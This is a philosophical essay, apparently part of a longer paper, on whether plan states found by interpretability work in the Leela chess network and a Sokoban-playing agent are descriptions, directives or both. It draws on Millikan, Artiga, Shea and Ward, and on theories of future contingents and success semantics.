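Millikan also considers what happens when such an announcement fails. Suppose the chair declares the meeting adjourned, but the members go on to debate three more motions. In one sense the announcement was true, because the chair has the power to adjourn a meeting by saying so. But it was also supposed to stop the proceedings and to make the members correctly expect them to stop. On her account, it therefore has a second truth condition and a satisfaction condition with the same content, and neither was met.

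### Artiga's argument

Artiga argues that Millikan's theory cannot limit PPRs to these cases, because it makes every representation a PPR. He starts with a definition of the relation between a producer and a consumer. The producer has the function of helping the consumer by producing a state *R* when some state of affairs *S* obtains. The consumer has the function of producing an effect *E*, and a minimal explanation of how it has done so has to mention *S*. The argument then goes as follows:

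1. Necessarily, a state *R* is a representation if and only if it stands between a producer and a consumer that are related in this way.
2. Necessarily, if *R* does so, then (a) there is some *S* that a minimal explanation of the consumer's success has to mention, and (b) *R* is supposed to make the consumer produce some effect *E*.
3. Necessarily, if (a) holds of a representation *R*, then *R* describes *S*.
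4. Necessarily, if (b) holds of a representation *R*, then *R* directs the consumer to produce *E*.

Every representation must therefore have both descriptive and directive content. A belief about an umbrella would also be a command, and an order to close a door would also be a description.

Artiga thinks this also removes the main reason for believing in PPRs. A simpler theory could say that basic representations are only descriptive. Supporters of PPRs reply that their theory can explain where pure directives came from, since evolution could have separated the two sides of an earlier PPR. But they cannot explain this separation if no representation can have just one side.

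One objection Artiga considers is that a representation only has to help its consumer, and need not be supposed to make it do anything in particular. He answers that helping a consumer means contributing to its functions. Besides, descriptive content depends on what the consumer needs to succeed, so without a definite set of effects there would be no definite descriptive content either.

A more promising reply is that a representation loses its directive content when it no longer has a fixed response. Artiga finds this view in the work of the philosopher David Papineau and in Millikan's 2004 book *Varieties of Meaning*, where she denies that representations without a practical purpose settled in advance are PPRs. He imagines beavers that react to a slap in many ways: some hide, others attack, and others stop and think. On Millikan's theory, the slap could still represent danger, because all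 of these reactions helped only when there was danger. But this explanation has to specify which reactions count. According to Artiga, the slap is then supposed to produce this set of reactions, so by premise 4 it has directive content again.

One could also restrict the category to basic representations by naming a feature that only they have. Artiga replies that the feature would have to be objective and explain the difference in content. Simplicity cannot be that feature, because Millikan also counts human intentions and some sentences as PPRs. She also sees a continuum from human thoughts to the simplest signals, such as the chemical messengers in an animal's body, which makes it harder to find a point at which one kind of content disappears.

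### Replies to Artiga

Millikan replied to the paper in a comment that her *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) dates to 2023. She says Artiga misunderstood her position and left out central features of the theory that are incompatible with his argument. Other accounts of the theory offer a starting point for such a reply.

His definition requires every producer to respond to some *S*, which fits descriptions better than directives. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* distinguishes two forms of cooperation. The producer of a description has to make a representation that matches the world, while the producer of a directive makes a representation to guide the consumer, which then has to make the world match it. If directives have their own form of cooperation, premise 1 is false as Artiga states it, and pure directives are possible.

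This does not completely remove the difficulty. An order to close a door normally works only if the door is open, and an order to open it only if it is closed. The required condition therefore varies with the order, much as the nectar's location varies with the dance. To deny that the order describes the door, Millikan would have to say that the speaker's job is to give the hearer a goal, not to inform them about the door. That is plausible, but it gives the producer more influence on content than her emphasis on the consumer suggests.

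The answer to premise 4 is stronger. Directive content requires a rule *g* that connects each form of the representation with a result. The umbrella case has no such rule, because the action depends on the person's desire *d* as well as the belief *r*, so it is a function *h*(*r*, *d*). With the same belief, the person may fetch the umbrella to stay dry or leave it there for a friend. The belief contributes to a whole set of actions, as Artiga says, but does not specify any of them.

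The line between the two cases is not sharp. Artiga mentions a rat that has learned to press a lever when a light goes on, but does so only when it is hungry. He cites Millikan's 2004 book for the view that the rat's representation is still a PPR. The difference seems to be that hunger determines whether the rat acts, whereas a person's desires determine what the belief is used for. An animal with three or four drives would be somewhere in between. A difference of degree can still be objective, though it is awkward if every representation must clearly belong to one category.

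One can also defend the category without relying on Millikan's theory of content. Many simple organisms adapt their behaviour to their surroundings with no sign of reasoning from facts and goals. A kind of state that both describes the surroundings and directs behaviour, without inference, helps explain how they do this. If a theory of content cannot allow for such states, one may conclude that something is wrong with the theory.

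This defence works best for simple organisms. People have beliefs and desires and can combine them, so their behaviour does not by itself require PPRs. The case for treating intentions as PPRs therefore has to rest on Millikan's argument about economy. The defence also raises the question of whether the simplest states are representations or merely triggers. Millikan compares them to the number zero, since counting them as representations is useful for showing what they have in common with more complex ones.

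### Conditions to check in a network

If Artiga were right, it would be trivial to call a plan state a PPR, because every representation in the network would be one. The conditions therefore have to be strict enough for some representations to fail them. On the reading of Millikan that answers Artiga best, a state in a network must meet the following:

1. Something in the network produces the state, and something uses it. The two may share components. Interventions can test for use.
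2. The network has the weights that produce and use the state because of what such states did in training. For the DRC, this means that they helped to earn reward. For Leela, it means that they helped to match the search's choice of moves and the results of games. An ablation of the finished network is only indirect evidence of this.
3. The state has the function of bringing about a specific result, and a different value of the state should bring about a correspondingly different result. Steering can test this.
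4. Some use of the state normally succeeds only if the world is, or will be, as the state represents it. If the two contents coincide, as in an intention, it is not enough that the agent later does what the state represents, because a pure directive that the agent obeys would also match the outcome. One has to find a further use of the state as information, such as planning other moves around it or estimating the reward.
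5. The same activations have both roles. If some channels only inform and others only direct, the network has two representations that work together. To test this, an experimenter can change the state and see whether the action and the further use both change to match.
6. The state guides action without first having to combine with a separately represented goal. Other information may delay or block the action, as with the bees that ignore a dance pointing to water. But if changing the goal makes the same state lead to entirely different actions, the state is a description.

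## What would make a state about a future position true?

On Millikan's theory, a plan state is partly a description only if some use of it succeeds because the world is, or will be, a certain way. To be partly a description, it therefore needs a truth condition. In the running chess example, the probe's output, "rook to h4", doesn't settle what that condition is, because it could be read as a forecast, a conditional or an evaluation. These differ in what makes them true and in how they are affected if nobody plays the line.

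### Three readings of the rook on h4

As a forecast, the state means that the rook will land on h4 on the 3rd move. Only the rest of the game can make this true. It is false if nobody plays the line, if Leela starts with another move, if Black replies differently, or if Leela later misses the mate.

Jenner and colleagues gave the network a board, recorded its move probabilities and went on to the next puzzle without playing any moves. Taken literally, the forecast is therefore false in every puzzle, even when the probe finds the right square. The puzzles come from real games, but the players may have missed the winning line, and the network has no information about whether they did.

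If someone removes the nectar after a bee has danced, the dance is false, but it is still about nectar. Leela's states might likewise be forecasts because of their history in training, even if the abnormal setting of the experiment makes them false. That history gives little support to this reading for the policy head, which learned to match the search on a single board, whatever moves followed. It gives more support for the value head, which learned to match the result of the game.

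Read as a conditional, the state means that if the knight goes to g6 and the pawn takes it, rook to h4 is mate. In textbook logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. Every such conditional would then be true if the line weren't played, even one in which the mating move was a rook move that does nothing.

The rules of chess allow a stricter definition. A legal move *m* on a board *b* always leads to the same new board, which can be written *b*·*m*. If *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ are the knight move, the capture and the rook move, the conditional is true when

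*b*·*m*₁·*m*₂·*m*₃ is checkmate.

The present board and the rules determine whether the conditional is true, so it stays true or false even if nobody plays the line or no game follows. If the network had the same state on the altered board, the state would be false, because the h-file is blocked there and the same moves do not give mate.

Mellor and Bradley (2022) argue in *Conditionals* that someone who acts to bring about a result relies on believing both that acting will bring it about and that not acting will fail to. For the action to succeed as a means to its end, both conditionals must be true, whether or not their antecedents are. An agent therefore needs truths about lines it does not play. If Leela plays the knight to g6 in order to win, the success of this choice depends partly on what would have happened after another move.

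As an evaluation, the state means that this is the best line. Let *V*(*b*) be 1 if the player to move can force a win, 0 if the outcome with best play is a draw, and −1 if the player is lost. Since the players take turns,

*V*(*b*) = max −*V*(*b*·*m*),

where the maximum is over all legal moves *m*. A move is best if it reaches this maximum, and a line is best if every move in it does. An evaluation can be false too. If the readout after layer 4, which favours the quiet rook move to c4, expresses an evaluation, it is a false one.

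Like the conditional, the evaluation is true or false whether or not anyone plays the line. But it also depends on the alternatives. If a second, unrelated mate appeared on the board, the conditional about h4 would stay true, but the line to h4 would no longer be the only best one. The evaluation also depends on what "best" means. The definition above assumes perfect play, whereas Leela learned from an earlier network's search. If the best line is the one that search would rank highest, a state that repeats the search's mistakes still counts as true.

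### A box that goes right

The same three readings apply to an arrow in the Sokoban network that marks a square "right":

- Forecast: the next box to leave this square will go right.
- Conditional: if the agent pushes a box right from here, the box can go on to a target.
- Evaluation: right is the best way for a box to leave this square.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the other boxes are out of the way and the best route is the shortest one that works. Whether an arrow is true then depends on how we read it.

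| Case | Forecast | Conditional | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The box goes right, by the shortest route | true | true | true |
| The box goes right, by the longer of two working routes | true | true | false |
| The box goes right, into a corner that is not a target | true | false | false |
| The box goes down, by the shorter of two working routes | false | true | false |
| Right is the shortest route, but the level contains no agent | false | true | true |

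The probe's labels are based on the forecast reading, because Bush and colleagues could assign them only once the episode was over. But a high probe score does not show that this reading is right. The agent solves nearly all levels, so in most episodes the push that happens is also one that works, and the first two rows account for most of the data.

Levels that the agent fails are more informative. An experimenter could label the same boards twice, once by what the agent did and once by what a solving program recommends, and see which labels the activations match better. When the agent is about to push a box into a corner, the arrows should point into the corner if they are forecasts and away from it if they are evaluations. A mismatch between the arrows and the agent's behaviour would count against the forecast interpretation, but a match would not be decisive, since an agent that wrongly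 considers the corner push best would also have an arrow pointing there.

### How open is the future?

Forecasts raise a problem that philosophers have discussed since Aristotle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* defines its subject as sentences about future events that can occur or not occur. Aristotle's example is "There will be a sea battle tomorrow". If this sentence is already true or false today, then whether the battle happens seems already settled, and nothing the admirals decide tonight can change it.

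The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* sets out a medieval version of the argument. If there is a battle tomorrow, it was already true yesterday that there would be one in two days. Nobody can now change what was true yesterday, so nobody can prevent the battle. The same reasoning applies if there is no battle, so whatever happens tomorrow happens necessarily.

Anyone who holds that the future is open has to accept something counterintuitive. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz gave sentences about undecided events a third truth value, "undetermined". But in his system, "either there will be a battle or there will not" is also undetermined, although it seems plainly true. Arthur Prior, who founded the modern logic of tense, held that a forecast is true only if the event is unavoidable. On his view, "there will be a battle" and "there will be no battle" are both false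 while either outcome is still possible.

The logician Richmond Thomason proposed supervaluations, under which a forecast is true if it holds in every possible future, false if it holds in none, and otherwise neither. Unlike Łukasiewicz's system, this makes "either there will be a battle or there will not" true, because one of the two outcomes occurs in each possible future.

Others say that one possible future is the actual one, even though things could go differently, and that a forecast is true if it holds in that future. Philosophers call this future the "thin red line". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomason objected that if the future is really open, no possible future deserves to be called the actual one. The philosopher Alex Malpass says the choice between such theories depends largely on logical and semantic details.

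For the Sokoban agent, these theories all give the same answer. Let *b* be the board and *h* the network's hidden state. If the agent always takes the action with the highest score, the next board and hidden state are

(*b*′, *h*′) = *F*(*b*, *h*),

where the rules and the trained weights fix the function *F*. Applying *F* again and again gives the rest of the episode. Only one future is possible, so a forecast that holds in it holds in every possible future, and also in the marked one. The arrow is already true or false when the network forms it. This assumes that nobody interferes, since an experimenter who edits the hidden state replaces *h* with something *F* would not have produced.

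If the agent drew its actions at random from the policy's probabilities, and every action had at least a small chance, then on Thomason's view most arrows for distant pushes would be neither true nor false, because some unlikely series of steps would lead elsewhere. Giving the forecast a probability would be more useful. In a chess puzzle where Leela gives exactly 50% to each of the two moves it must play, a version that drew its moves from those probabilities would complete the line a quarter of the time, even against an opponent certain to give the expected reply. Computers usually produce their random numbers by a fixed procedure, so the future may still be settled, but nothing in the network could reveal which number comes next.

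De Florio and Frigerio (2023) discuss the principle that if it rains today, yesterday's forecast "it will rain tomorrow" was true. Many people find this obvious, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that the forecast was not true when it was made. The labels for the Sokoban probes follow the same principle, which is harmless for a deterministic agent. In a chess game against a free opponent, however, once the rook reached h4, the principle would imply that Leela's forecast about h4 had been true all along, even though Black could still have made it false two moves earlier.

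### The opponent's reply

In the running example, Black's only legal move is to take the knight, so even an opponent who chooses freely can only do that, resign or run out of time. Most chess positions allow several replies, and even the filtered puzzles need not have a forced one.

Leela cannot make its opponent capture anything, so what it encodes about the capture is not an instruction it could carry out. The state might be a forecast that Black will take, which is false if Black does something else. It might be an evaluation that taking is Black's best reply, whose truth does not depend on what Black actually plays. It could also be a supposition, the "if" part of the conditional about the rook. A supposition is neither true nor false by itself, because working out what follows if Black takes does not involve claiming that Black will.

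A forced win does not require a forecast of the reply. The move *m*₁ forces mate on the 3rd move if

for every legal reply *m*₂ there is a move *m*₃ such that *b*·*m*₁·*m*₂·*m*₃ is checkmate.

A player who can check every reply does not need to forecast which one is coming, but a player who can check only a few can use forecasts to choose which ones to check. Leela's input gives the pieces, castling rights and similar facts but does not identify the players, so Leela could not forecast what a particular opponent will do. At most, it could forecast what players in its training games tended to do, and those players used search and presumably chose good replies most of the time.

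Evaluations and forecasts of the reply would therefore be hard to tell apart in Leela. Cruz could read the opponent's landing squares from the network but found no significant direct effect of patching them. These results are compatible with an evaluation, a forecast or a supposition.

The reply also raises the question of what a free agent would do in a situation that never arises. Suppose Black has two reasonable replies to a knight move, but Leela does not play it. Is it true that Black would have taken the knight? The sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis Molina thought that such questions have answers and that God knows what every free person would do in any circumstances, even ones that never arise. Someone who thinks free choices leave the future open may deny that there is any such fact to know.

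Claims about Leela's own future moves are easy to check. An experimenter can set up the position after the capture and run the network on it, as Jenner and colleagues did when they filtered their puzzles. So "if the pawn takes, Leela will play the rook to h4" is true or false even if no game follows. It differs from the claim that the rook move would be mate, because Leela might not play the mating move.

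Nuel Belnap and Mitchell Green argued that a theory with one marked future must specify what would happen at every possible moment, including moments that never arise. A fixed policy does this for the agent's own choices. But the Sokoban agent's action depends on its hidden state as well as the board, so it may act differently on the same board depending on how it got there and how long it has been computing.

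### Deriving truth from success

Millikan's theory derives a state's truth condition from the history of its use. Success semantics instead derives it from the conditions under which the actions the state causes succeed. *Success semantics* (Nanay, 2012) traces this idea to Frank Ramsey's 1927 remark about a chicken that believes certain caterpillars are poisonous. The chicken's actions are useful if and only if the caterpillars are poisonous, and this gives the belief its content.

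J. T. Whyte extended the idea to all beliefs in 1990. Let act(*r*, *d*) be the action that a state *r* and a desire *d* cause together. Then

*C* is the truth condition of *r* if, for every desire *d*, *C* guarantees that act(*r*, *d*) fulfils *d*.

In the puzzle, *r* is the state about h4 and the action is the knight move. If the desire is to win, the knight move succeeds if the rook move gives mate after the knight is captured and Leela then plays it. Otherwise, Leela has given away a knight. So the truth condition of *r* seems to combine a conditional about mate with a conditional forecast of Leela's next choice.

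This result depends on what counts as the action. Nanay raises the same difficulty for reaching towards an apple, grasping it and lifting it, because correctly representing where the apple is makes several of these more likely to succeed. He restricts the theory to the states that immediately guide actions, and picks the largest action whose success the representation makes more likely, whatever else is going on in the person's mind.

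For Leela, that points only to the knight move. The network keeps nothing between turns, so the state about h4 does not cause the later rook move, and whether Leela wins depends on what it computes on its next turn. But considered only as a move, the knight move succeeds when the knight lands on g6, which any legal knight move to g6 achieves whether or not mate follows. The mate is part of the truth condition only if the move's purpose counts.

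It is unclear what desire to attribute to Leela, or whether it has one. Candidates include winning, keeping an advantage and choosing the move the search would have chosen. If the desire is to win, the state is true when the knight move wins. If the desire is to match the search's choice, the state is true when the search would have preferred the knight move, which is an evaluation.

Whyte's formula refers to every desire because the same belief should be able to serve different desires. Suppose a father playing chess against his daughter sees that a knight move leads to mate, but wants her to win. He will avoid the move, and his choice succeeds because the mate is there. Leela never plays to lose, but an experimenter could retrain only its policy head to avoid winning moves, leaving the layers below unchanged. If the state at h4 then made the knight move less likely, the network would be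 using the same information for the opposite goal, which would support treating the state as a description.

Another objection to Whyte is that an action's success depends on many beliefs at once. The usual answer is to compare the different actions that one belief contributes to, much as one solves simultaneous equations. A state about a rook on h4 might support a knight sacrifice on one board and a queen sacrifice on another. Both sacrifices work only if the rook wins once it gets to h4, which is a more specific condition than "the knight move wins".

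An action can also fail because of something the agent has no belief about. Somebody may be right that the cookies are in the cupboard but find the door locked. Whyte added a belief that nothing stands in the way. Nanay objects that people often act when they think they merely have a chance of success, so they need no such belief. Defining the added belief as whatever would guarantee success makes the theory empty. Nanay's own version requires only that a correct representation make success more likely. In *Still Unsuccessful*, González de Prado Salas (2018) argues that the revised versions leave the theory's problems unsolved.

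External obstacles, such as locked doors, are less of a problem in chess, where the rules define everything that can happen. After the knight move and the forced capture, only Leela's own next choice could prevent the future position from occurring.

Degrees of confidence are a harder problem. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (2014) shows that a partial belief can lead to an action that succeeds when the belief is false. Its example is Ida, who half believes something and accepts a free bet that pays her $500 if it is false. Leela's states also come in degrees. If a state about h4 is too weak to displace the quiet rook move as Leela's first choice, that choice is right when there is no mate. The formula therefore works only for states strong enough to decide the move.

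### What the later stages need

The layers after layer 10 use information from h4 to help choose the first move. If this information were a forecast that the rook will land on h4, using it to choose the knight move would be circular, because the rook's arrival depends on Leela playing that move. The conditional avoids this problem because it concerns what the knight move would make possible.

Patching supports the same conclusion. Suppose that activations patched in from the altered board make Leela abandon the knight move, and that these activations amount to "nothing for the rook on h4". As a conditional, this is false of the original board, which explains Leela's mistake. But it is true as a forecast, because Leela no longer starts the line and the rook never reaches h4. On the forecast reading, the state is therefore correct even though it led Leela to miss a mate.

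The network also keeps information about lines it does not choose. Cruz reports that head L12H12 favours the link from the 3rd move to the 1st in the puzzle's best line even in some puzzles where Leela prefers another move. Such states would be false if they were forecasts. Leela makes only one first move, so at most one of two competing forecasts can come true, but conditionals about both lines can be true. The policy head can then compare the first moves they support.

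That comparison is also a reason not to read the state at h4 as a verdict on the best line. Such a verdict depends on the alternatives, and the network seems to use the information from h4, among other things, to reach it. But the second half of the conditional must include some evaluation of the rook's move to h4, because many useless moves are also possible after the capture. The rook heads appear to compute what the rook would do from h4. The best fit is therefore something like "if the knight goes to g6 and the pawn takes, rook to h4 is strong".

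"Strong" is a safer general description of the follow-up than "mate". In the composed problems described earlier, Leela often found the first move of a forced mate even though its value head did not show a near-certain win. In such positions, any conditional it relies on may represent only that the follow-up looks promising.

The Sokoban arrows are different, because a winner-takes-all mechanism removes some of them even though the routes they mark would work. Before this happens, the arrows for two equally good routes can be read as two conditionals, each about a way the box could go. But if the removed arrows meant only that a box could go that way, the network would be deleting true information.

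After this competition, the remaining arrows match what the agent is going to do more closely than what is possible or best. They may mark the longer of two routes if that one connected more strongly. The stages that turn arrows into steps need a single direction, which a list of open routes would not give them. The forecast reading therefore fits these settled arrows best of the three. But an instruction to push the box that way would also need a single direction, and it would not have to be true.

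## What would it be for such a state to be carried out?

If a settled arrow in the Sokoban network is an instruction, it is satisfied when the push it marks happens. But the push can happen without anything carrying out the instruction. The agent might push the box to the right by accident while walking somewhere else, just as a shopper with eggs on their list might come home with eggs only because the shop was giving them away. On Millikan's theory, a consumer carries out a directive when it produces the result because of the directive and has the function of producing such results.

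### What uses the states

In the Sokoban network, the arrows for boxes shape the arrows for the agent, which the next-action channels turn into a step. This chain is the consumer of a box arrow. Because the hidden state carries over between steps, an arrow can guide a push many steps after the network forms it.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the chain by editing path channels directly rather than using a probe. At 10,000 moments of play, they tried to make the agent take a different action. Edits to the box channels succeeded 86.3% of the time and edits to the agent channels 53.2%. The agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but the test also included moments when it was. An attempt counted as a success if any alternative action worked, so these are best-case figures, like those from the earlier probes.

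Leela has no such chain for the rook move, because it keeps nothing between turns. If the state at h4 directs anything inside the network, it directs the knight move.

Two other parts of the system could count as consumers of Leela's states. One is the value head, which shares the network's main body with the policy head but only estimates the result of the game. The other is the search program in the full chess engine, which uses the policy's probabilities to select which moves to examine.

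### What training rewarded

The basic rule of reinforcement learning changes the Sokoban agent's weights after each action *a* in proportion to

(*G* − *V*) · ∇ log *p*(*a*).

Here *G* is the reward the agent went on to collect, *V* is the value head's estimate of that reward, and *p*(*a*) is the probability the policy gave the action. ∇ is the direction in which to change the weights to make the action more likely. Training makes the action more likely if *G* is higher than *V* and less likely if it is lower. Taufeeque and colleagues used a variant called V-trace, which corrects for cases where a slightly older copy of the network may have chosen the action.

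The reward depended on what happened to the boxes. This rule would not have reinforced an arrow that matched the agent's later pushes but had no effect on them, though such an arrow might have helped the value head. Training therefore kept the arrows at least partly because they helped the agent get boxes onto targets.

Leela's policy head had a different task. If *v*(*m*) is the share of visits that the earlier network's search gave to move *m*, and *p*(*m*) is the policy's probability for that move, the standard measure of error is

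−Σ *v*(*m*) log *p*(*m*),

which is smallest when the two match. Nothing in this formula depends on what happens after the move. With the same boards and visit counts, the policy's training would have been identical if nobody had ever played the moves. The value head did learn from the results of games, but its job was also to predict.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that reinforcement learning produces agents but supervised learning, which trains a system on the right outputs, does not. Both kinds of system learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs, which is enough for agency by the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria. But reinforcement learning is also sensitive to what an output leads to (its instrumental value). Butlin says it produces systems that use the effects of their outputs on later inputs to do well over a whole episode, while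 a supervised system only learns to give better outputs for individual inputs.

By this standard, the DRC is an agent and Leela's policy network is not. The DRC's habit of walking in circles is a good example of instrumental value, since the steps reduce its reward and help only by giving the network more time to plan.

Leela's training rewarded only agreement with the search. If the search had mostly visited losing moves, Leela would have learned to favour those. One could object that the training did involve instrumental value, because the search preferred moves for what they led to, and a knight sacrifice has little other value. But this sensitivity to consequences was in the search, and Leela learned from the search's results.

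### Does Leela describe a search?

On Millikan's theory, a state's truth condition is what had to be the case for its consumer to succeed in the past. The policy head succeeded when its probabilities matched the search's visits, even where the search was wrong. So if the policy gives the knight move 71%, the natural truth condition is that the search would give it 71% of its visits. No search runs when the network plays alone, so the description concerns what a search would do if one were run.

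Leela's output can be about the search while a state inside the network is about chess. Similarly, someone predicting a competent judge's verdicts needs beliefs about the evidence as well as the judge. Leela's only input is the board, and a state about the rook on h4 helps it match the search because the rook move really is strong there. If the search regularly overrated a certain kind of rook move, though, training would have favoured states that reproduced the mistake, and it would be harder to tell whether those states were about the move's strength or the search's evaluation of it.

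The case for a directive role comes from the full engine. Programs of this kind usually visit next whichever move has the highest value of

*Q*(*m*) + *c* · *p*(*m*) · √*N* / (1 + *n*(*m*)).

*Q*(*m*) is the average result the search has found for the move so far, *n*(*m*) is the number of visits to it, *N* is the total number of visits, and *c* is a constant. The search therefore visits a move more often when the policy gives it a higher probability. In self-play training, where a program learns from its own games, the policy then learns to predict these visits. So the policy both predicts and influences the search, and its states may persist partly because they guide the search well.

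However, the network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned to match targets from an earlier model's searches, so its own outputs did not guide those searches. When they later retrained the network, they again rewarded it for matching a target rather than for good results.

People's choices may be a better source of a directive function. Leela's users normally run and evaluate it with search, and Jenner and colleagues used the strongest officially supported network available when their project began. If people copy a network because it guides search well, each copy has the function of guiding search under Millikan's first condition, which covers copies that exist because of what earlier ones did.

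This plausibly gives the policy's output a directive function, but it doesn't turn the state at h4 into an instruction to move the rook there. The output directs the search to examine the knight move, which the search can still reject. Programs of this type also limit the policy's influence during self-play by adding random noise to it, so that the search looks at other moves too.

### Does gradient training count as selection?

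These arguments assume that training can give a state a function the way natural selection gives one to a heart. That is open to doubt, because gradient training adjusts one set of weights a little at a time and has no population of networks in which the better ones leave more copies.

The reply is that Millikan's functions explain why something is still there, and training can supply such an explanation. Suppose a weight *w* carries activity *x* into the next unit. Each update changes it by

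Δ*w* = −*η* · *δ* · *x*,

where *η* sets the size of the change and *δ* measures how much the error would grow if the unit's input increased. The update therefore depends on the activity that actually occurred and on its bearing on the error. The changed weight then produces new activity, which later updates correct in turn. In the Sokoban network, the weights behind the competition between arrows had the right signs within the first 1% of training, and they kept growing afterwards. It would be hard to explain this if they had not helped to earn reward.

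A subtler objection is that natural selection tries out variants, while a gradient calculates what a small change would do. A weight might then exist because it was calculated to help, rather than because it had already helped. This applies more to Leela than to the DRC. During training, the DRC tries actions and the resulting rewards determine which ones it repeats, although its weights are still adjusted by calculation. Leela is given the target without trying anything. Even so, a calculated change affects Leela's later outputs, and if it makes them worse, further updates tend to undo it. The difference from selection doesn't seem large enough to deny Leela's states any function.

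Training can also leave useless parts in a network. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the DRC's 96 channels and described them as not very useful. So a state doesn't have a function merely because a trained network contains it. There is better evidence that the path channels have a function, since erasing their memory badly damages play and similar channels appeared in other, separately trained networks.

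Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, offers a way to avoid the dispute. He calls an outcome a "task function" of a system if the system produces it robustly, in varied circumstances, and some process has "stabilized" it. He counts learning as such a process, alongside natural selection and contributions to an organism's survival. Getting boxes onto targets is a good candidate for a task function, because the training rewarded it and the agent does it on nearly all new levels.

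### Shea's account of directives

Shea does not require a separate producer and consumer. Instead, he asks how a state *R* helps explain the system's performance of its task functions. In simplified form, his definitions for a state that carries the relevant information about a condition *C* are:

- Directive content: *R*'s producing *C* is part of the explanation.
- Descriptive content: the fact that *C* holds when *R* occurs is part of the explanation, in a way that does not depend on *R*'s producing *C*.

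Without the last clause, every successful directive would also be a description. A state that directs an animal to get sugar makes the animal more likely to get it, but that alone doesn't make the state a forecast.

Some directives also pass the descriptive test. When a person is about to raise an arm, the motor command also makes muscles in the legs and torso tense, which keeps the person upright. The tensing works only if the arm is about to rise, but it would work just as well if the state had only detected the coming movement rather than caused it. Shea therefore gives the command descriptive as well as directive content.

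A box arrow that marks "right" meets the directive condition because it helps get boxes onto targets by causing pushes to the right. The state at h4 does not meet the condition for the rook move, because the explanation of how Leela matches a search depends on the fact that the rook move would be strong, not on the rook later reaching h4.

Leela's state might instead direct any one of several first moves, since the same follow-up can support a knight sacrifice on one board and a queen sacrifice on another. On Artiga's argument, the state's directive content would be this whole range of alternatives. Shea replies that a long list of alternatives is too mixed to explain why a system produces a particular outcome, or why training stabilized it.

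### Instructions and triggers

A state can easily produce a result without representing it. A heartbeat makes the blood carry oxygen round the body, but it would be strange to call the heartbeat an instruction. *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026) therefore proposes a stricter test. A directive state is a representation only if it can bring about its outcome through different behaviours, and otherwise it is only a trigger. Its contribution must also be specific, so that fine changes in the state lead to fine changes in the outcome.

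The next-action channels fail this test. Taufeeque and colleagues could change the agent's action in 99.7% of cases by editing the pooled channels and in 98.9% by editing the grid channels. But each channel leads to a single step in a fixed direction and has no other way of achieving its result. So on Ward's account, the channels that give an experimenter the most control over the agent are triggers.

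A box arrow is a better candidate for a state that can be carried out. To push a box right, the agent has to reach the square to the left of the box, and its route depends on where it starts and which squares are free. The same arrow can therefore lead to different walks, and changing the arrow's direction can change the direction of the push.

Shea would not demand this flexibility. He objects to the philosopher Carolyn Price's similar requirement because it would exclude motor programs, the states that drive particular movements. On his account, the next-action channels could still have directive content. The box arrows meet both standards, so the disagreement does not affect them.

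Ward acknowledges that her test depends on how finely one divides up behaviour. If beating at 80 beats per minute and beating at 90 count as different behaviours, even a heartbeat can achieve its result in several ways. This problem is less serious in Sokoban, because the agent that Taufeeque and colleagues studied has only four actions, one for each direction. Two walks differ if their sequences of actions differ.

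### The satisfaction conditions of an arrow

In the made-up level described earlier, a box can go either along the top of a room and down, or down the left side and along the bottom. The box is in column 2, row 2 and the target is in column 5, row 4, counting from the top left. If the network has settled on the second route, it has "down" arrows at (2, 2) and (2, 3), and "right" arrows at (2, 4), (3, 4) and (4, 4).

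If the "down" arrow at (2, 2) is a directive, its satisfaction condition is:

the next time the agent pushes a box off (2, 2), the box moves to (2, 3).

From (1, 1), the agent can fulfil this condition with one step right and one down. From (5, 1), it needs three steps left and then one down to fulfil the same condition.

| What happens | Is the condition met? | Does the agent carry out the arrow? |
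|---|---|---|
| The arrow leads the agent to push the box down | yes | yes |
| An experimenter overrides the agent's choices and makes it push the box down | yes | no |
| The agent pushes the box right | no | no |
| The episode ends before the box moves | no | no |

The "right" arrow at (2, 4) is slightly different, since no box is there yet. Read as an instruction, it is conditional: if a box gets to (2, 4), push it right. If none ever does, the instruction seems to lapse rather than fail.

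None of these conditions involves the target. The agent may push the box down and still lose the level through a mistake elsewhere. Shea distinguishes directives about a goal, such as getting sugar, from directives about the means, such as moving a hand to a certain place. The arrow concerns the means. The network also has channels that mark targets, but these may only describe where the targets are. In the earlier probing study, editing the information about the next target rarely changed what the agent did, so there is little evidence of a separate instruction to put a box on a particular target.

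The condition also needs a different form when two boxes will cross the same square. If the first should go right and the second down, the long-term "down" arrow must direct the later push, not the next one. The later push is already part of the plan, so the arrow is like an intention to act later, not an option still under consideration.

### Routes that lose

Suppose now that both routes are still open, so the box's square has both a "down" arrow and a "right" arrow. In the similar level that Taufeeque and colleagues built, the "right" arrow disappears because the weights make the "down" channels reinforce themselves more strongly, even though both routes are equally good.

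The losing arrow could be a directive that was too weak. Shea notes that many organisms have conflicting directives and need a way to rank them, often by strength. For example, a person who wants both to read and to go for a walk may do whichever they want more. The push to the right never happens, so the losing directive goes unfulfilled. But the agent didn't fail to carry it out, because the network dropped it before the agent reached the box.

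Reading the arrow as an instruction more naturally explains why the network deletes both routes that run into a wall and routes that another has replaced. An instruction is useless if it can't be followed or if another has replaced it. If the arrow instead described a way the box could go, deleting a blocked route would correct a mistake, but deleting a replaced route that was still possible would remove a true description.

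A third possibility is that the arrow neither describes nor directs. The logician Gottlob Frege distinguished grasping a thought from judging it to be true. For example, someone can work out what would follow if the shops were shut without believing they are shut. A person can also consider a route without intending to take it.

Shea finds something similar in rats. Some cells in a rat's brain are active when the rat is in a particular place, but they can also become active when it is elsewhere and planning a route. He suggests that such a cell may then represent something like "suppose you were at *x*", and the next cell in the sequence that *y* would be nearby. He leaves open another explanation, on which each cell represents only part of a content and the connection between the cells expresses the claim. In the DRC, the extension kernels also compute where a box could go next before the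 network has settled on a route.

Taufeeque and colleagues say that the agent's later moves do not fully predict the activity in the path channels, partly because some of it represents alternative plans that the agent rejects. We would expect to see activity for routes the agent never takes if the channels held options under consideration, but also if they held weak instructions that stronger ones override.

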